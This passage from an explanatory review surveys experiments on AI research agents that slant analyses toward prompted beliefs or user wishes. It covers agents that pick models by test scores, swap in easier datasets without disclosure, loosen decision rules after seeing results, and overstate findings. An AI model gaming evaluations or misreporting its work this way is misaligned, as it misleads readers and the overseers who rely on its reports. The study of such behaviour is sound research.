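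The 95% is high partly because 84% of those outcomes had changed in some way, often only by becoming more complete. A program that flagged every outcome would have been right 84% of the time. The published figures imply that the method wrongly flagged about a quarter of the unchanged outcomes. At the same error rates, if only 30% of outcomes had changed, about 60% of its flags would be correct, and a reviewer would spend a lot of time on false alarms.

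Ying and colleagues also compared entries within one database, where outcomes have labelled fields. Journal papers report outcomes across text, tables and supplements, so accuracy would probably be lower there. But the test used old models (GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini), and newer ones may do better.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since the method costs $0.13 to $1.80 per trial, depending on the model. Checking all 1,746 German trials would cost about $230 to $3,100. The method can also examine a plan before the study starts. In the trials that Ying and colleagues assessed for completeness, only 13% of the outcomes in the original registrations were completely defined, and the method identified 91% of the incomplete ones. A registry could use it to find vague plans and send them back for revision, as the administrators in Edinburgh do by hand.

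A tool that reads only a plan and a paper can't find analyses that appear in neither document, such as the 99 unreported models in the immigration experiment. Finding those requires the agent's logs. RegCheck's developers are working on a version that compares planned analyses with the code researchers ran. This would suit agents, since they can hand over all their code.

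## Experiments on how agents choose what to report

Audits of human research have to start from the finished paper because people rarely record the analyses they try and abandon, whereas agents can save all of them. Researchers can also run the same agent many times on the same data, changing only the prompt, to see how much the prompt affects the reported result. In experiments so far, three things have slanted agents' reports: a belief stated in the prompt, a user's wish for a particular answer, and the scoring rule a system uses to rank its own results. A preregistered plan would constrain some of these influences much better than others.

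### A belief in the prompt

The immigration experiment was one of four that Miao and colleagues ran, all on questions that divide human researchers.

| Question | Data | Opposing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | About 152,000 survey respondents, 1985–2016 | Pro-immigration or anti-immigration |
| Does coffee affect health? | A US health survey of adults, 2013–2023 | Pro-coffee or anti-coffee |
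| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | About 51,000 US high-school students, 2019–2023 | It does harm, or the harm is doubtful |
| Does the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | 5,912 people in the American Gut Project | It does, or the link is doubtful |

For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the other, which makes 160 runs and 16,000 fitted models. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, for a total of about $270. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompts included instructions to do a rigorous analysis, but none to p-hack or reach a particular result.

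On all four questions, the agents' reported results shifted towards their assigned beliefs. In the immigration data, each agent estimated how much support for government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs gave estimates that were on average 2.0 percentage points higher than those from agents with anti-immigration beliefs. Miao and colleagues compared this gap with results from 42 teams of human researchers who had analysed the same survey and stated their own views. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration human teams was 2.8 points, so the agents' gap was about 72% as large. That percentage is only a rough guide, because the human teams were not assigned their beliefs and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

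The results of the two groups of agents differed much more in statistical significance than those of the two human camps. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The average Z-statistics of the two human camps differed by 0.6, and those of the two groups of agents differed by 5.7. A reader of one report from each group of agents could easily find two significant results that contradicted each other.

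Agents could produce a gap even when the data contained no effect. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The agents still disagreed in line with their beliefs, though the gap shrank to 0.8 points. Chance patterns can matter even in a survey of 152,000 people, because the immigration figures vary only between those combinations. An agent that fits 100 models therefore has many accidental patterns to choose from.

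### Exploring, then selecting

Each agent saved its results after every round, so Miao and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened steadily through the tenth round as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. Miao and colleagues attribute this growth to exploration. The gap widened further when the agents chose final models that were closer to their beliefs than the average model in the tenth round, which Miao and colleagues attribute to selection. Exploration and selection each contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

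In the immigration data, the estimates depended a lot on how an agent measured immigration. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses that had passed an AI review, including some from agents with no stated belief. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. Analyses that used the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) were especially likely to give a negative estimate, while those that used the flow of new arrivals had about five times the odds of a positive one. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs used flows more often and stocks less often than the other agents did.

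An agent's notes suggest how this could happen without intent to cheat. Two agents with opposing beliefs ran almost the same simple regression and got almost the same negative result. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding, but the pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to adjust for stable differences between countries.

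That is a legitimate reason for another analysis. Across the 4,392 analyses, this adjustment also made a positive estimate slightly less likely, so it wasn't an easy way to get the answer the agent expected. The agent's belief seems to have affected which results it accepted and which it treated as problems to solve. Human researchers do the same when they check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

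### Fixing the question did not close the gap

Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment to check whether the gap arose only because agents were answering different questions, such as how immigration affects support for public housing rather than health care. This time, the quantity to estimate was fixed in advance. Every agent had to report the effect of the stock of immigrants on a combined score for welfare support, so it could no longer choose the outcome or the measure of immigration. The gap persisted, but the paper plots it without giving its size, so it may have shrunk.

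This matters for preregistration because the human plans that Bakker and colleagues scored usually specified the outcome measure but not the statistical model. The agents in the repeat experiment could still choose the model, sample, survey years and control variables, and those choices were enough for their beliefs to show in their results.

The experiment doesn't show how often agents would search like this without being told to. In the prompt, Miao and colleagues required 100 models, told the agents to vary seven kinds of choice and warned them not to settle on one method early. They also told the agents to approach the analysis from their assigned perspective and reminded them of it at the start of every round, which is stronger than merely mentioning a belief. A similar gap appeared when they replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, so the results do not depend on one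 company's software.

### When a belief makes little difference

A second experiment found that beliefs alone had much less effect. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses using four language models and three datasets. The datasets covered red cards in football, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and television news and political opinions in the United States. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose its own data cleaning, variables and model.

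The prompts came in five versions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one described it as plausible. The other two told the agent to look for supporting evidence, one much more forcefully than the other. An AI auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results or the wrong quantity, leaving 3,303 runs.

Even with the quantity fixed, runs with identical instructions often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. In the data on television news, estimates ranged from negative to positive. The agents' support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most forceful prompt than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Most of that increase came from the instructions to look for support. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible had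 a modest effect.

This seems to conflict with the result on immigration, but that experiment required agents to fit 100 models and reminded them of a belief ten times, while Bertran and colleagues did neither. Even in the immigration experiment, belief made almost no difference in the first round, before the agents had seen any results. Belief may therefore matter mainly when an agent keeps searching and can react to what it finds. Neither team tested this directly, and the experiments also differed in their models, datasets and types of belief.

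The evidence on humans is also unsettled. Miao and colleagues took their human comparison from a 2026 paper by Borjas and Breznau, which found that researchers' results matched their views on immigration. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2022 paper from the same project, in which Breznau and many co-authors found no strong link between researchers' beliefs and their results. If the 2022 paper is right, the agents in the immigration experiment showed a bias that is hard to detect in people, rather than imitating a human one.

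### A user who wants a particular answer

Users can also say what they hope to find. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) measured the effect of this using simulated data with a known answer. The data were the prices that 50 hospitals charged in six departments over five years, during which 18 of the hospitals went through a merger. The merger eventually raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, and had no effect in the other three departments. The average effect across the six departments was therefore 4.17% by the end. Because prices rose gradually, a sound analysis that averaged over the whole period after the merger would give about 2%.

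Allen and Peterson gave the data to 14 models with one of three requests. The neutral request was to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they do not. Most models answered each request 30 times, but the Gemini models answered 15 times because they cost more to run. Allen and Peterson then repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, which brought the total to 2,160 responses.

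When users said which result they wanted, the models' estimates shifted towards it, especially among the models that performed best. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate when the request was neutral, but their estimates fell sharply when the user wanted to show no effect. Newer models tended to be both more accurate and more easily swayed. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model has more ways to reach the desired result if it can identify several ways to analyse the data and infer what the user would like to hear.

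The stability measure exaggerates this trade-off. It divides the drop in each model's estimate under pressure by its neutral estimate. A one-point fall therefore counts as a 50% drop for a model that starts at 2%, but a 10% drop for one that starts at 10%. Since the true effect was small, accurate models had small neutral estimates, and any given change made them look less stable. A weak model that found nothing under the neutral request would have had no effect to reduce.

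The drop for the leading models is still a problem, even if the comparison with weaker ones is less reliable. Part of the drop may come from how the models described their results. When Allen and Peterson compared average estimates, they counted a conclusion of "no effect" as zero, whatever number the model had calculated. A model could therefore run the same regression for every user and call the same small increase real for one and negligible for another. Committing to a regression in advance would not prevent this, but committing to a rule for when an increase counts as real would.

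For *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran 640 sessions with two coding agents, using data from four published studies that had found no significant effect. They tried eight prompts, which works out at ten sessions for each combination of agent, study and prompt. Using published null results makes p-hacking easier to spot, because a large significant effect would be suspicious. The agents refused open requests for significant results, but some ways of framing the request weakened this resistance and led them to search for larger estimates. Miao and colleagues note in their summary of the work that ordinary hints about the expected direction produced only modest shifts.

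Bertran and colleagues had less success getting agents to resist, but their auditor rejected many of the resulting analyses. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs with the neutral prompt or a stated belief, and 53% to 57% of runs with instructions to look for support. The rates varied widely between models: under the most forceful instructions, it rejected 48% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 84% of runs by Qwen3 Coder. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but didn't eliminate them, so some slanted analyses were good enough to pass the audit.

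Refusals also offer limited protection, because a model trained to refuse p-hacking may not recognise "I want to show that prices rose" as pressure. The user in the hospital experiment didn't ask for anything improper, and many researchers describe their projects the same way.

### Systems that choose by their own test scores

A research agent can select flattering results because its developers gave it a scoring rule that rewards them, even when nobody has told it what they believe or want. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two systems from 2025, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. Both run machine-learning experiments, score the results and use the scores to decide which experiments to develop or report.

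Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, and keep the test data for a final measurement of the chosen version. If they choose a version by its test score, that score is no longer an independent measurement, as with the benchmark winners discussed earlier.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the two systems chose in this way. They invented a task that no language model could have seen in training, in which a program must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. Each system ran 20 research projects on it. From each project, the team picked five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version of each set with only the test scores reversed, so the candidate with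 the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score.

Each system made 200 choices from the original sets and 200 from the reversed ones. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates from both.

| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
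| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores. AI Scientist v2 relied on them more, and nearly half the time it chose the candidate that was worst on everything else.

The reversed sets were unusual, however. A model that does very well in training and validation but badly on the test might have a bug, and a careful person who saw all three scores might also avoid it. That would explain some of the move away from the top candidate, but not why AI Scientist v2 so often preferred the bottom candidate, or why the systems could see test scores before choosing.

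The harm depends on the size of the test set and the number of candidates. Suppose five methods are truly 80% accurate and their errors are independent. On a test set of 10,000 examples, like the one Luo and colleagues used, measured scores would typically be off by 0.4 percentage points, and the best of the five would look about half a point too good. On a test set of 100 examples, it would look nearly five points too good. Methods tested on the same examples often make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the overestimate, but an agent can try far more than five methods, which increases it.

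### What the same systems did not do

Luo and colleagues also looked for more blatant misconduct and mostly didn't find it. To check whether the systems trained on the test data, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly should then score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels in training.

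Several of the 40 runs did score higher, including three at 100%. The systems got these scores by replacing the dataset with one they had generated themselves or by using only part of it, not by looking at the test labels. Luo and colleagues identified seven runs with such substitutions, two by Agent Laboratory and five by AI Scientist v2. In its logs, Agent Laboratory gave the reason that a smaller or artificial dataset made the work faster. It did not mention the change in either of its two papers, and AI Scientist v2 did not always disclose the change in its own.

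The result misleads readers about as much as cheating would, because a paper that reports 100% accuracy on a benchmark is false if the agent tested its method on something else. But the agent had taken a shortcut, and a check designed only to catch training on test data would not have flagged these runs.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse of metrics either. They gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors to the test data that lowered one measure more than the other. A system deliberately misusing metrics would have reported only the higher one. Agent Laboratory's choice instead depended on the order in which the instructions listed the measures. When one particular measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, regardless of which one the errors lowered more. When the other came first, it usually reported both. AI Scientist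 v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used something else, such as a different standard score or one it had made up. With only ten runs for each combination of order and errors, the experiment could have missed a weak preference for flattering measures.

The systems showed similar carelessness and bias in choosing benchmarks. Luo and colleagues asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets listed in random order. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across five levels of difficulty when it was given no information about earlier results. When it was shown the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%.

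The system could have used high previous scores to identify easy datasets. But it might also have taken them as a sign of a well-established benchmark, so its preference for high-scoring datasets doesn't prove that it was trying to make its own method look good. Either way, a reader of the finished paper would see strong results on four datasets and wouldn't know about the other 16, which were harder or just came later on the list.

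The systems tested are now more than a year old. For some of the work, Luo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini, which newer models have far surpassed. Better models might make fewer arbitrary choices and follow instructions about datasets more closely. But they wouldn't necessarily stop selecting on test scores, because that problem arises when developers let the scoring rule use those scores.

### Which kinds of selection a plan could constrain

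Selection by a system's own scoring rule is the easiest kind to prevent. A plan can require the agent to choose between candidates by validation score, run the winner once on the test data and report that result. Software can enforce this by hiding the test data until the agent has chosen, so nobody has to trust the agent. A plan that lists the datasets and metrics would also expose the substitutions that Luo and colleagues found, if a reviewer compared it with the code the agent ran. But an agent that prefers easy benchmarks will put them in its plan, unless somebody else chooses the benchmarks or the software draws them at random.

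A belief in the prompt is harder to deal with, but the immigration experiment is encouraging. Agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results in the first round, when they had to design their analyses before seeing any results. A plan written at that point would probably have contained little of the bias that developed later. This evidence is indirect, because the first-round figures are averages over ten models, and an agent that had to commit to a single model might have made a more partisan choice. It might also have learned in training which measure of immigration tends to give which answer.

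The gap survived when Miao and colleagues fixed the outcome and the measure of immigration, so the plan would also have to fix the sample, the control variables and the model. Bertran and colleagues provide some evidence that a detailed specification works. They gave agents one human team's documented analysis of red cards in football, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's result, and the decisions the team had left undocumented didn't change the conclusion. This was one specification for one dataset, and others may leave agents more room to reach different results.

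A preregistered plan protects least against bias toward the answer a user wants, because the user usually reveals that preference before the agent writes the plan. Allen and Peterson doubt that preregistration is enough, since it assumes that analysts would be reliable if they had less incentive or opportunity to slant their work, and models have no career incentives. But a plan limits opportunity whatever the motive. If the agent has locked its code and decision rule before it can read the data, it can't later change the analysis to favor a certain answer.

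The agent could still pre-hack. If its user wants to find no effect, it could register an average over all six hospital departments in the first few months after the merger, when prices had hardly risen. An overseer could have a separate agent write the plan from a neutral description of the question. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the data and code, which would let a reviewer see what the user asked for. Allen and Peterson suggest asking the model the same question in neutral, favourable and unfavourable terms and checking whether the conclusion changes. Each run costs a few dollars, so an overseer could also apply that test to the plans before any agent opens the data.

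None of these measures stops a user from discarding an unwelcome result and starting again with a new agent and a new plan. Doing so would mislead readers in the same way the company did when it ran 20 honest agents and submitted one paper.

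## Whether agents keep to the plans they write

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on whether research agents follow their own plans, in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They gave two agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, the same survey data as in the immigration experiment. They also gave them the hypothesis that more immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human teams had already tested. Each agent completed 20 independent runs with an ordinary prompt, 20 with a stated belief and 20 with an instruction to select supporting results. The researchers compared the agents with 20 of the human teams, drawn at random.

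The prompt required the agent to first write an analysis plan of up to 750 words, excluding tables and figures, without running any analyses. The agent then had to execute the plan "exactly as written", apart from minor changes and documented deviations, and choose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support or not testable.

The prompt listed what the plan had to contain, including the countries, survey years, outcomes, control variables, model and sensitivity analyses, but it did not require a decision rule. The data files were in the agent's working directory from the start, so only the instruction kept it from looking at them before it wrote the plan.

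### Models planned and models run

The agents' plans were much longer than the human ones. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the same study, gives median lengths of 151 words for the human teams, 702 for Codex and 1,090 for Claude Code. The human figure is misleadingly low because it counts only the spreadsheet cell where each team described its model. Claude Code's median is well over the 750-word limit, unless tables account for the difference.

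The agents also seemed to plan more models, and Claude Code ran far more than anybody else.

| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of models planned | 9.8 | 18.6 | 20.3 |
| Average number of models run | 17.1 | 17.9 | 52.9 |
| Published ratio of run to planned | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

These figures don't reliably show that Codex kept to its plans or that Claude Code ignored its own, because of how Alizadeh and colleagues counted the planned models.

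They multiplied the number of outcomes in each plan by the number of ways it measured immigration. The seven possible outcomes were support for each of six policies and a combined score. The three possible measures were the stock of immigrants, the flow of new arrivals and the change in that flow. The counts came from coded records of the registered designs for the human teams, and from a search of the plan's text for the agents.

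A plan that mentioned every outcome and two measures scored 14, and one that mentioned all three measures scored 21. Every plan scored between 14 and 21. The averages are consistent with 18 of Claude Code's plans scoring 21 and two scoring 14, and with 13 of Codex's scoring 21 and seven scoring 14. Since the prompt required all six policies, the score mostly reflects the task and is weak evidence of what the agent meant to do.

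The method can overcount the models in a plan. A researcher who intends to test only the combined score, once against the stock of immigrants and once against the flow, is planning two models. If the plan also names the six policies that make up the score, the method counts 14. Three of the Codex runs produced exactly two models. They may have followed their plans exactly or abandoned most of them, and the ratio can't distinguish these cases. Codex's average of 1.0 also doesn't show that any single run did what it had planned, because the runs ranged from 2 to 58 models.

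The method can also undercount the models a plan calls for, because it leaves out sensitivity analyses. According to the draft, 90% of Claude Code's plans included refitting the model with one country left out at a time, which adds 17 models if there are 17 countries. All of its plans included comparing different sources of immigration figures. Running 21 combinations with three sources would take 63 models, more than the 53 that Claude Code averaged. Alizadeh and colleagues found many near-identical models within each agent's output and attribute them mainly to repeated robustness checks on one preferred specification. The plans therefore probably included much of the apparent excess.

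They also write that every Claude Code run exceeded its planned number of models. That can't be quite right, because the smallest run had 14 models and no plan called for fewer than 14.

### Promised methods that never ran

A better test of adherence is to check whether the code uses each method in the plan. The two versions of the study allow a rough comparison, since the draft counts the methods that Claude Code's plans mentioned and the later version counts those that its runs used.

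All 20 plans mentioned a binary logit, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, but only 14 runs fitted one. Nineteen plans mentioned two-way fixed effects, which adjust for stable differences between countries and for changes that affect all countries at once, and 15 runs used them. Four plans mentioned Bayesian models, but none of the 1,058 models Claude Code ran was Bayesian.

These gaps suggest that some runs dropped parts of their plans, but they don't prove it. A plan can mention a method in order to reject it, and the counts of what the agents ran, which Alizadeh and colleagues call approximations, came from automated searches of the agents' code and output. Nobody has yet gone through these plans decision by decision, as auditors have done with plans written by people.

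An agent could also follow a plan exactly and still make choices that the plan leaves open. In a separate experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to reproduce 72 estimates from the 2014 paper that first reported no general effect of immigration. The agents matched about 1% of the estimates exactly when they had only a written description of the methods, and essentially all of them when they had the original code.

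The paper had left out four choices about how to prepare the data, including how to treat 999,996, the code for "no answer" in the 1996 income data. Depending on how an agent filled these gaps, the sample for each outcome could change by up to about 1,000 people. The direction and significance of the estimates were more stable. Working from the description alone, Claude Code got both right for 69% of the estimates and Codex for 78%. A plan in words can therefore settle roughly what an agent will find, but holding an agent to an exact number requires registering its code.

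### The same estimates and the opposite conclusion

The most important result is about the final step, where the agent turns its estimates into a verdict. In the third set of runs, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The table compares these runs with the ordinary ones.

| | Claude Code, ordinary | Claude Code, told to select | Codex, ordinary | Codex, told to select |
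|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that significantly supported the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Verdicts of "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts went from 10% support to 90%, while its estimates rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change that could be due to chance with 20 runs. Someone who checked only the estimates would conclude that the instruction had almost no effect.

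Claude Code could reach opposite conclusions from the same estimates. In an ordinary run, it fitted about 53 models, and on average about ten of them significantly supported the hypothesis. An agent could cite those ten to report "support" or the other 43 to report "lack of support". Only a decision rule specifies how many of the 53 have to agree, or which one counts.

Some of the ordinary plans had strict rules, such as one that required at least four of the six policies to show a significant negative effect. Rules of this type appeared in six of the 20 ordinary runs and in two of the runs told to select.

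Of the runs told to select, three openly loosened their criteria. One announced after the analysis that it would count the direction of the estimates, and declared support because 16 of 18 were in the predicted direction. If there were no effect, 18 independent estimates would line up this well about once in 1,500 tries, but these were far from independent because they all came from the same survey and immigration figures. Another run acknowledged that its conclusion depended on which summary it used, then relied on a looser count instead of its plan's primary test, which was not significant. The third treated a p-value of 0.10 as good enough.

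### How much a missing rule explains

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to plans that left out the decision rule. Under the ordinary prompt, nine plans had no rule, and two of those runs ended in support. When the agents were told to select, 12 plans had no rule, and at least 10 of those runs ended in support.

Their own figures show that omission can't be the main cause. Only three more plans lacked a rule than before, yet the number of runs that declared support rose from two to 18. It would have risen to fewer than three if runs without a rule had still declared support at the ordinary rate of two in nine and runs with a rule had still never done so.

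Verdicts changed just as sharply among the runs that did have a rule. None of the 11 under the ordinary prompt ended in support, while at least six of the eight told to select ended that way. Runs without a rule could account for no more than 12 of the 18 verdicts of support, so at least six must have come from runs with one.

Codex's results are further evidence against the explanation. None of its ordinary plans had a decision rule to constrain its conclusions, yet it declared support in only two more runs when told to select. An agent without a rule can choose its conclusion, but whether it does depends on how it responds to the request.

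Claude Code also quoted a rule from its plan in half of its ordinary conclusions, but in only two of the 20 it wrote when told to select. At least four runs therefore had a rule and declared support without quoting it. Some of them may have satisfied the rule, since the plans could have set easier rules to begin with. Codex's plans shifted toward easier rules. Five of its runs told to select, compared with one ordinary run, counted a significant effect of either the stock or the flow as support, which gives the hypothesis two chances to pass.

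If a preregistered plan has no decision rule, the agent can still choose what to conclude from the estimates, even when the plan specifies the models carefully. The rule has to be strict enough that some results would fail it, and code or someone other than the agent has to apply it to the estimates. The prompt could also have asked for a rule, since direct questions seemed to help human researchers fill gaps in their plans.

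The 90% figure comes from a prompt with contradictory instructions, so it doesn't measure how often Claude Code slants its conclusions unprompted. Apart from the request to select, the prompt told the agent to follow its plan and not to tune the results. Claude Code mostly obeyed the request, while Codex mostly didn't. The wording may also have mattered, because a request for "defensible" alternatives sounds like ordinary diligence. The agents that Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested also complied more with some framings than with others.

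Human researchers' conclusions don't always match their estimates either. Among the 73 human teams, the share of results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. But nobody told those teams to look for support, so the study doesn't show whether people would have responded as Claude Code did.

### Two experiments on one survey

The remaining runs tested whether giving the agent a belief would change its results. The prompt began by telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The mean effect barely changed for either agent, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, which is very slightly away from the stated belief. Verdicts of support rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four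 for Codex, but chance could easily explain both changes.

This looks like the opposite of what Miao and colleagues found with the same survey, where agents with opposing beliefs reported clearly different effects. The agents in the newer study had to write a plan first, which may explain the difference, but the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
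|---|---|---|
| Analysis plan | None | Written before any analysis |
| Number of models | 100, in ten rounds that built on earlier results | Up to the agent |
| How the prompt conveyed the belief | Repeated every round, with an instruction to work from that perspective | Stated once, at the start |
| Groups compared | Two opposing beliefs | One belief and no belief |
| Main result compared | The one model each agent chose to report | The average of all the models each agent ran |
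| Language models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, then GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |

Several of these differences would make a belief's effect look smaller in the newer study even if planning did nothing. Two opposing beliefs can push the results in opposite directions, so the gap between them should be larger than the gap between one belief and none. Averaging over every model a run fitted also dilutes any bias in which models the agent chose to emphasise. And a belief stated once in the prompt is easier to ignore than one repeated ten times.

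Planning is still a plausible part of the explanation, because the gap in the earlier experiment appeared only when agents could react to their results. But agents can also react less because they aren't asked for 100 models, and the newer study has no comparison group of agents that were given the same belief but didn't write a plan.

For a proper test, researchers could give each agent one of two opposing beliefs and randomly assign half the agents with each belief to write a plan first, keeping everything else the same. With 20 runs in each of the four groups, this would cost only about $134 at the earlier experiment's price per run.

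The belief may also have affected the plans. In one run the draft describes, Claude Code wrote that it expected the hypothesis to be supported and would therefore design a test "more — not less — capable of detecting an effect". It still concluded that the hypothesis lacked support, but pointed out that 16 of its 20 estimates were negative. Another run adopted a fairly lenient rule that required a significant effect on the combined score and agreement in sign for four of the six policies. It then declared support with a p-value of exactly 0.050. An ordinary run had required significant results for four of the six policies, plus three of ten sensitivity checks. A reviewer who compared the lenient run with its plan would find nothing wrong with the verdict, because the agent had chosen the lenient rule before it started. Two cases in 20 don't establish a pattern, but pre-hacking by an agent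 would look like this.

### Drift when the work gets hard

A short task such as analysing a survey rarely forces an agent to give up its plan, but longer projects do. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea from proposal to finished paper with little human help. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hypotheses and a detailed plan, and Claude Code ran the experiments. Three of the four attempts failed, and Trehan and Chopra list drift from the plan among the main causes of all three failures.

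One plan was to train a world model, which learns to predict how an environment will respond to an action, together with a method that searches through possible sequences of actions. Claude Code started the training, ran into time limits after about 1% of the steps, and rewrote the script to use a simpler, standard method. It described the replacement as more efficient and in line with current research. The new script might have worked, but it no longer tested whether the two methods could be trained together.

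In another project, an error in building the baseline (the existing method the new one had to beat) led to a series of simplifications. Trehan and Chopra also saw the agent treat long training times as bugs to fix and switch to a small test mode when a task had many steps.

The agent changed the experiment because the planned one was hard to run, and these deviations don't look like attempts to get a favourable result. The systems that Luo and colleagues tested similarly swapped in smaller datasets to save time. A person who can't run the planned experiment will often stop and say so, but the agent kept going until it had an experiment that ran.

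Comparing the code with the plan would easily reveal this kind of drift, because the code used different methods from those in the plan. The trace log would also help, since the agent announced its new strategy as it made the change. The finished paper would be less reliable. Trehan and Chopra report that their agents declared success despite obvious failures and exaggerated the importance of the work, with phrases like "the first ever paper" on a subject. In one project, the agents went on to test hypotheses even though the baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, which made any comparison meaningless.

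The agent that evaluated the experiments often missed these problems because, according to Trehan and Chopra, it relied on the experimenting agent's summary files instead of the raw logs. They recommend that reviewers, human or AI, work from the raw output. They also had the experimenting agent record its decisions in a new file at the end of every session, and did not let it edit or delete earlier files.

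The fourth project produced a paper on why a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards can fail. An experimental conference for AI-written research accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. Even in this project, people worked with Claude Code on a round of edits to tone down overoptimistic claims.

Four projects are too few to estimate how often agents drift. Trehan and Chopra noted failures as they saw them but didn't count them, and people ended most of the failed experiments before the agents could decide what to do. The models also date from 2025. Newer ones can work much longer without losing track of a task, so they may drift less, but no one has repeated these projects with them.

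### Papers without plans

Agents already write papers in much larger numbers. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) describes the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, run by the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich, in which agents write empirical papers on economic policy and compete against one another. The economist Scott Cunningham collected all 651 papers the agents had written and had an OpenAI model analyse them, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*. The papers estimate policy effects from real data, and the agents received no human guidance.

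Cunningham mainly wanted to know about rhetoric, or how agents think researchers present their findings to readers, although the title of his post asks whether the agents p-hack. A collection like this might reveal p-hacking in aggregate, but readers can't tell whether any one agent departed from its plan without seeing the plan.

Checking the papers by hand would also be slow. The TARG group's reviewers typically needed 50 minutes for a plan on the Open Science Framework. At that rate, 651 papers would take more than 540 hours, and agents could write another 651 in that time.

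### Results that fall short of the write-up

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that could measure how far agents' claims exceeded their results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran it in October 2026. The agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, although they had used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

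The agents' write-ups overstated these results. Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". As with Claude Code's verdicts on immigration, a reader who relied on the agent's prose would misunderstand what the experiments had shown.

Epoch AI could spot the exaggeration because it had chosen the standard of comparison before the agents started and knew how well the human technique performed. Readers of an ordinary paper by an agent have no such standard unless the plan contains one. In machine learning, the plan could specify how large an improvement has to be, over which baseline, on what data and averaged over how many repeated runs. Software could then check the final score against that threshold, so the agent would explain the result but not decide whether it had succeeded.

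## Systems that lock an agent's plan before it sees the data

In the experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues, only a sentence in the prompt kept the agents from opening the data before they wrote their plans. In a frozen-plan system, software controls access to the data and prevents later changes to the plan. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for brain-imaging research. A language model writes the plan, but ordinary code runs the analysis and determines whether the agent may report a finding as supported.

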